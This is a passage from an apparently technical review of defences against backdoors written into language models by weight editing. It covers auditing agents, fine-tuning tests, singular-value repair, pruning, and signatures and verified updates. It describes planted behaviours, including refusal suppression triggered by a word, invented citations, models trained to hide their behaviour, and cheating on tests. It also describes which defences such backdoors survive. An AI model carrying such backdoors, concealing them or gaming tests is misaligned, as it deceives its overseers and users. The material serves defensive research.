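A much less demanding check is to rerun TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with controls fine-tuned on the same mixture without the poisoned examples. Mean accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the controls, but TruthfulQA scores moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, and those that made the model negative raised it. An inspector should therefore treat an unexplained rise as a warning too.

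The result has no threshold or false positive rate. A real inspector would also lack the matched control, and comparing the suspect model with the original would not separate the backdoor's effect from that of any legitimate fine-tuning.

All these models were fine-tuned, so the shifts may not occur after a direct edit. TruthfulQA questions do not normally contain the trigger, so the shifts were probably side effects of training on poisoned examples. A concept edit may have no such side effects, because Concept-ROT left benchmark averages almost unchanged.

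### What auditing agents have found

An inspector can let a language model decide what to ask instead of following a fixed list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They trained half the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess to it. Several behaviours depended on the subject being discussed. One model criticised AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, another invented citations on AI safety, and another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

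The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows success rates across all models, with 16 audits per model for each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
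| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an extra model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. Without the extra model, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them too little. This is encouraging for a concept-by-concept test, which also relies on variety rather than the investigator's own ideas.

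The choice of subject mattered in audits of the model that criticised AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents. When a sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. The investigator succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with either batches of forced openings or batches of text continuations. A concept list could help in the same way, but only if it were specific enough, because prompts about AI in general might not have set off a behaviour that appeared when the conversation turned to particular laws.

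A useful clue did not always lead the investigator to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming in that model, but the investigator asked only generic coding questions. Petri's summaries raised detection of a model that deferred to mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64 audits, but lowered detection of one preoccupied with animal welfare from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator relied too heavily on the summaries and explored less on its own.

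Results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Audits using batches of text continuations succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. These harder models may better indicate how the tools would perform on directly edited models, because direct editing involves no training documents that the model could reproduce.

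AuditBench contains no directly edited models. Every target had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure false alarms, and an investigator that must make ten guesses will also report planted behaviours in a clean model.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without being told what is wrong with it. Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. In another game, seeing only the models' answers was not enough for auditors to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

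### Testing for a payload without its subject

If the trigger subject is missing from the list, even thousands of prompts may reveal nothing. Kane and colleagues offer a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing when it appears. They fine-tune the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. They measure this with the ratio

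R = behaviour score with limited training / behaviour score with full training

and compare it with the ratio for a control model, or for other behaviours in the same model.

They first trained five models to misbehave when the system prompt indicated, in any of several wordings, that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, could not distinguish the five from clean controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters on 450 examples for 100 steps distinguished each of the five from its control.

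The method also worked on seven AuditBench models, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples were answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven models because they showed their hidden behaviour clearly compared with the original Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3.6, which has no known planted behaviour, training 5% of the parameters gave a ratio of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for two control behaviours.

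The share of parameters has to be right. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with too many, a clean model learns the behaviour as well as an edited one. The inspector also has to guess the payload and be able to fine-tune the model. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

The two tests could be combined, using limited fine-tuning to choose which payload to search for and the concept list to find its subject. Whether this would work on a direct edit is unknown. An edited model might learn the behaviour faster than a clean one, because its edited matrix already contains a vector that produces the payload and training might only need to make more prompts activate it. But training could also produce the behaviour without using the edit, and then the edited model would learn no faster.

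## Removing an edit and proving where weights came from

An inspector who cannot identify a trigger, or even tell whether it is a word or a subject, still has two defences. The inspector can repair the model by removing anything an attacker might have written into it, or establish where the weights came from and reject any model whose history is unclear.

### Dropping the largest components

An inspector with a trusted original can simply copy its matrix over the edited one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a repair that needs only the edited matrix. It relies on the tendency of an edit to appear among the largest pieces of the matrix's singular value decomposition, and removes the first k of them:

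W_repaired = W_suspect − (σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖrₖᵀ)

This calculation involves no training, no prompts and no guess about what the edit does.

The earlier two-by-two example shows the risk. The edited matrix was [[1, 0], [3, 1]], and removing the larger of its two pieces leaves about [[0.08, −0.28], [−0.03, 0.08]]. The key (1, 0) gave (1, 0) in the original matrix and (1, 3) after the edit. After the removal, it gives about (0.08, −0.03). The removal eliminates the payload, but also nearly everything else the matrix did. A real matrix has far more pieces, 4,096 in Llama 3, so removing 15 leaves more than 99% of them, although the missing ones are the largest.

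The main experiment used 310 ROME edits to single facts, ten for each of 31 types of fact. The table shows how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's, and how often the repaired model still gave the edited answer.

| Model | Original output recovered, one piece removed | Best recovery | Pieces removed for best recovery | Edited answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
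| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In GPT2-XL, the largest piece was almost identical to the edit, so removing it was nearly enough to undo the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread across several pieces. Removing two raised recovery to 28%, removing three raised it to 45%, and removing four raised it to 61%. On a second collection with more varied facts, the best results were 97% for GPT2-XL, 84% for GPT-J and 73% for Llama 3.

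Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the true one. At GPT-J's best setting, about 18% of prompts produced neither the edited output nor the original one. Some of these failures are harmless, such as GPT2-XL calling David Beckham a "footballer" after the repair instead of a "soccer player". Others are new errors, such as placing a highway in Mexico when the original model placed it in Georgia. Comparing only the next token can also hide errors. Llama 3 originally continued a sentence about Tim Tebow with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired version wrote "for the New York Jets". Both continuations begin with the same word, so a next-token comparison would count them as a match.

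A broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, and is zero when those probabilities are identical. With 15 pieces removed, the average divergence from the original model fell from 6.0 to 0.01 for GPT2-XL, from 11.6 to 0.2 for GPT-J, from 10.1 to 0.6 for Llama 3 and from 9.0 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5. These figures come from the same prompts as the edits, so they do not measure the effect on the models' other answers.

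### The cost to other abilities

The check on other abilities covered only Llama 3, with 15 pieces removed. It used six tasks, including general knowledge questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The repaired models did about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from edit to edit. Because the repaired models were compared with the edited models and not the original, the check could miss damage that the edit caused and the repair didn't fix.

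An inspector might also apply the repair as a precaution, without knowing whether a model has been edited. This would probably do little harm to an unedited model, since the detection test described earlier uses the same operation and left most five-token continuations unchanged in unedited GPT-J and Llama 3. But five tokens are too few to reveal a loss of reasoning ability.

The inspector also has to choose how many pieces to remove, but cannot measure recovery without the original. For ROME edits, the choice hardly matters, because removing 15 pieces came within 1.3 percentage points of the best result in all four models. The choice matters more for other editing methods. The next table gives the best recovery for each method, with the number of pieces removed in brackets.

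| Method | Model | One edit | 1,000 edits in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 74% (1) | – |
| MEND | GPT-J | 71% (1) | – |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | – | 59% (105) |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) |

Splitting the 1,000 edits into ten rounds of 100 changed these results by no more than two points where both figures are available. However, the number of pieces that must be removed ranges from one to more than 2,000, and removing too many can be as bad as removing too few. After a MEND edit to GPT-J, recovery fell from 71% with one piece removed to 11% with two, and was still only 55% with 15.

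AlphaEdit is harder to undo because its edits are less prominent among the largest pieces. For a single edit to Llama 3, the best setting removed more than half the pieces from each of five matrices. The test of the model's other abilities did not cover removal on this scale, so the 64% recovery may come with serious damage to them.

These experiments also applied the repair only to matrices known to contain the edit. In the GPT models, an edit makes the rows of a matrix much more alike, which would help an inspector find the right layer, but Llama 3 showed no significant increase in row similarity. An inspector who cannot locate the edit would have to repair every candidate layer, and the small losses from each repair could add up.

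### What this would do to a concept edit

All of these results concern edits to facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* does not test concept triggers, so any prediction about them has to come from the algebra.

A Concept-ROT edit adds a rank-one matrix in the same place as an ordinary ROME edit. If that matrix is prominent enough, removing the leading pieces of the edited weights should weaken it, whatever its trigger. The inspector would need to know the trigger only to confirm that the repair worked. One prompt shows whether an edited fact's false answer has gone, but a concept edit needs several test prompts, because they differ in how strongly they activate the trigger and a partial repair may stop only some of them from setting off the edited behavior.

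Suppose prompts with an average concept score receive the full payload vector, and the repair leaves half of the edit in place. An average prompt now receives half the vector, which may be too little to produce the payload, but a prompt with twice the average score still receives the full vector. Borderline questions could therefore stop triggering the payload while the backdoor remains, so an inspector should test a repaired model on the questions most clearly about a suspected subject.

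The repair could also damage the model's legitimate knowledge of the subject. The leading pieces mix the edit with the original matrix, so removing the computer science trigger may also remove some of the original's response to computer science. An inspector who suspects a subject should compare the model's ordinary answers on it before and after the repair.

An inspector who has the original model but wants to keep later fine-tuning could, in principle, decompose the difference between the two models and subtract only the piece that matches the suspected edit. This removes nothing from the original matrix, but it fails if the decomposition merges the edit with legitimate changes.

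### Retraining and pruning

Grimes and colleagues tested whether more training would remove the backdoor from models they had edited to answer harmful questions after the word "tartan". They used Safe-RLHF, a dataset with two answers to each prompt, training on the safer answer and skipping prompts where neither was safe. The training ran for 500 steps with LoRA adapters of rank 32. The table shows the attack success rate with the trigger.

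| Model | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, with adversarial training | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, with representation rerouting | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The last two models already had extra protection against jailbreaks before the edit. The largest fall, in Zephyr-7B, was only eight of the 159 test questions. Youssef and colleagues note that the paper introducing BadEdit, the earlier editing attack, also reported that the attack's backdoors survived fine-tuning.

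This is probably because ordinary safety examples do not contain the trigger. Training changes a matrix mainly along the input directions that the training text activates, so it has little effect on a direction that only "tartan" activates. The model can get better at refusing harmful requests that lack the trigger while the backdoor remains.

A concept trigger may be easier to train away than a fixed word. For example, a safety dataset that includes requests for help with hacking would partly activate a computer science trigger, and training the model to refuse those requests would counteract the payload. Triggers on subjects unrelated to harm, such as sculpture, would not be corrected this way. The experiment used only the fixed word, so it does not show how long a concept edit lasts.

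Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tried five versions on the fine-tuned backdoors in *ToxScreen*, removing either whole attention heads, whole MLP layers, the smallest weights across the model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

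| Payload | What they removed | Attack success rate, before → after | MMLU after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Half the attention heads | 21% → 10% | 43–45% |
| Answering harmful requests | Half the MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 43–45% |
| Answering harmful requests | Half the individual weights | 21% → 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone | Half the heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 44% |

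Hughes and colleagues conclude that pruning whole heads or layers weakens refusal backdoors, but not sentiment backdoors, faster than it weakens general ability. The unpruned models scored about 58% on MMLU. The pruned models with refusal backdoors kept about three-quarters of that score, but lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing. Few users would accept that loss to halve the attack success rate.

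Some of the improvement may not come from removing the backdoor. A badly damaged model is less able to write a harmful answer that the judge would count as a success, whether or not the trigger still works. For the negative tone, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived, but the judge may instead have rated some of the damaged model's text as negative.

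Pruning is also poorly suited to a ROME edit. Deleting a random half of the weights in W_down would, on average, halve the response of both the edit and the rest of the matrix. Deleting a whole MLP layer removes the edit if that layer contains it and otherwise leaves it intact. An inspector who knows which layer was edited can delete just the leading singular pieces, which is far less of the model.

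In TrojAI's final report, which covers backdoors in general, Reese and colleagues review methods that reject suspicious inputs, clean inputs or correct the model itself. They conclude that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem. The methods could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that no vulnerability remained.

Direct edits may be easier to remove than most of TrojAI's backdoors because they change so few weights. The ROME results for GPT2-XL support this, since almost every false answer disappeared after the repair. But a quarter of the false answers survived in Qwen2.5, and an inspector who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether a repair has worked. For important uses, replacing a suspect model with a copy from a known source is safer than repairing it.

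### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer publishes a model's hash, anyone who downloads the model can calculate the hash of their copy and compare it with the published one. A match proves for practical purposes that the two files are identical. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, so this check detects a ROME edit whatever its trigger.

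The downloader must get the published hash from somewhere the attacker cannot change, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its hash.

A mismatch proves much less than a match, because honest changes, such as fine-tuning or saving the same model in another number format, also alter the hash. Developers could make mismatches more informative by publishing a separate hash for each matrix. The hashes for the 224 attention and MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B would take up only about 7 kilobytes. An inspector without the original weights could then see which matrices had changed, and a single changed W_down matrix would be a strong reason to investigate. The hashes would not show what the change does, and they would help little after full fine-tuning, which changes almost everything.

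A digital signature also links the file to a person or organisation. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A model that was maliciously edited before signing will still pass this check.

An attacker can sign an edited model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. A signature therefore protects downloaders only if they know which key belongs to the real developer. A malicious model can also carry the developer's genuine signature if an employee edits the weights before the official signing or someone steals the key. But unlike any detector, a signature check rules out every kind of later tampering if the signed model was clean, including backdoors that no practical inspection of the weights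 could find.

Only people who handle the model file can make this check, so a newsroom's readers, for example, have to rely on the newsroom to do it. Youssef and colleagues rate "indirect" users, who encounter a model's output in articles, social media posts or software, as the group most vulnerable to malicious edits, because they have no information about its origin.

### Verifying a claimed update

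A signature on the original model no longer applies once someone fine-tunes that model. The uploader can sign the new file and state how they made it, but repositories did not verify such statements as of early 2025, when Youssef and colleagues wrote. Youssef and colleagues call for verifiable updates, meaning evidence that the published weights result solely from the claimed training. They propose this as future work and do not specify a procedure.

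The most direct procedure would be to repeat the training. The verifier would start from a copy of the original with the correct hash, use the same data in the same order and compare the resulting weights with the uploaded ones. The two sets may not match exactly, because different hardware can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The difference would be

W_uploaded − W_repeated = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ + E

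where E is the numerical drift between the two runs and the first term is the edit, if there is one. This is the same problem as finding an edit beneath honest fine-tuning, but with the fine-tuning replaced by something that should be much smaller. In the earlier example, fine-tuning moved each weight by about 0.0001, and an edit needed a singular value above about 0.009 to be visible. If repeated runs differed by only 0.000001 per weight, and the differences behaved like random noise, the threshold would fall to about 0.00009. Small rounding differences can grow during training, so the real gain would depend on how closely the verifier can reproduce the original conditions.

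Repeating the whole run takes as much compute as the original training. To reduce this, the uploader can record the weights and the data used at regular intervals, and the verifier can repeat only some of those intervals. The uploader must commit to the record first, for example by publishing hashes of the saved weights, so that they cannot rewrite it after learning which intervals the verifier will check. If one of 100 intervals contains a hidden edit, repeating ten at random has only a 10% chance of including it. The verifier could improve the odds by first looking for intervals with an unusual change, such as a jump in one matrix.

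A verified training record shows that the stated data and procedure produced the weights. This is strong evidence against a direct edit, because no recorded training step would account for one. It is weaker evidence against data poisoning, because an attacker can accurately record every step of training on poisoned examples. The verifier would have the data and could search it for such examples, but some uploaders could not agree to this because their data is private or they have no right to share it.

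Adapters offer a more practical route for some updates. Youssef and colleagues note that LoRA typically adds about 1% more parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the uploader publishes the adapter separately, users can check the base model's hash and apply the adapter themselves. An adapter can still contain a backdoor, but the inspector knows exactly which weights are new and has far fewer to examine. This benefit disappears if the uploader publishes only the merged model.

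### Declared edits and locked models

Youssef and colleagues also propose an "Edit Declaration Badge" for hosting platforms. If publishers disclosed which editing methods they had used and which facts they had changed, their models would receive a badge and a prominent place in curated collections. The scheme is voluntary because compulsory verification of every model would be hard to implement.

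A declaration doesn't prove that the publisher has listed every edit. An attacker could declare nine honest corrections, omit a tenth edit that is malicious, and gain credibility from the badge. Platforms would therefore need to check at least some declarations, or the badge could make dangerous models look safer.

A publisher's declaration of its edits is useful mainly because it gives an inspector a specific claim to test. If the publisher declares nine facts edited with MEMIT and no other changes, the difference from the original should generally have rank nine in each edited matrix, apart from rounding. A tenth component would contradict the declaration. The inspector could also compare the recovered keys with the nine declared subjects. Even if the inspector can't tell what an extra component does, the false declaration would give the platform a reason to remove the model.

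A more ambitious proposal is to train models that only authorised people can edit. An edit made without a secret key would damage the model's general abilities, so ordinary benchmarks would expose it. The developer would keep the key or share it with trusted organisations. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult to build. The scheme would also prevent independent users from making harmless corrections to an open model, and it would not protect against an insider with the key.
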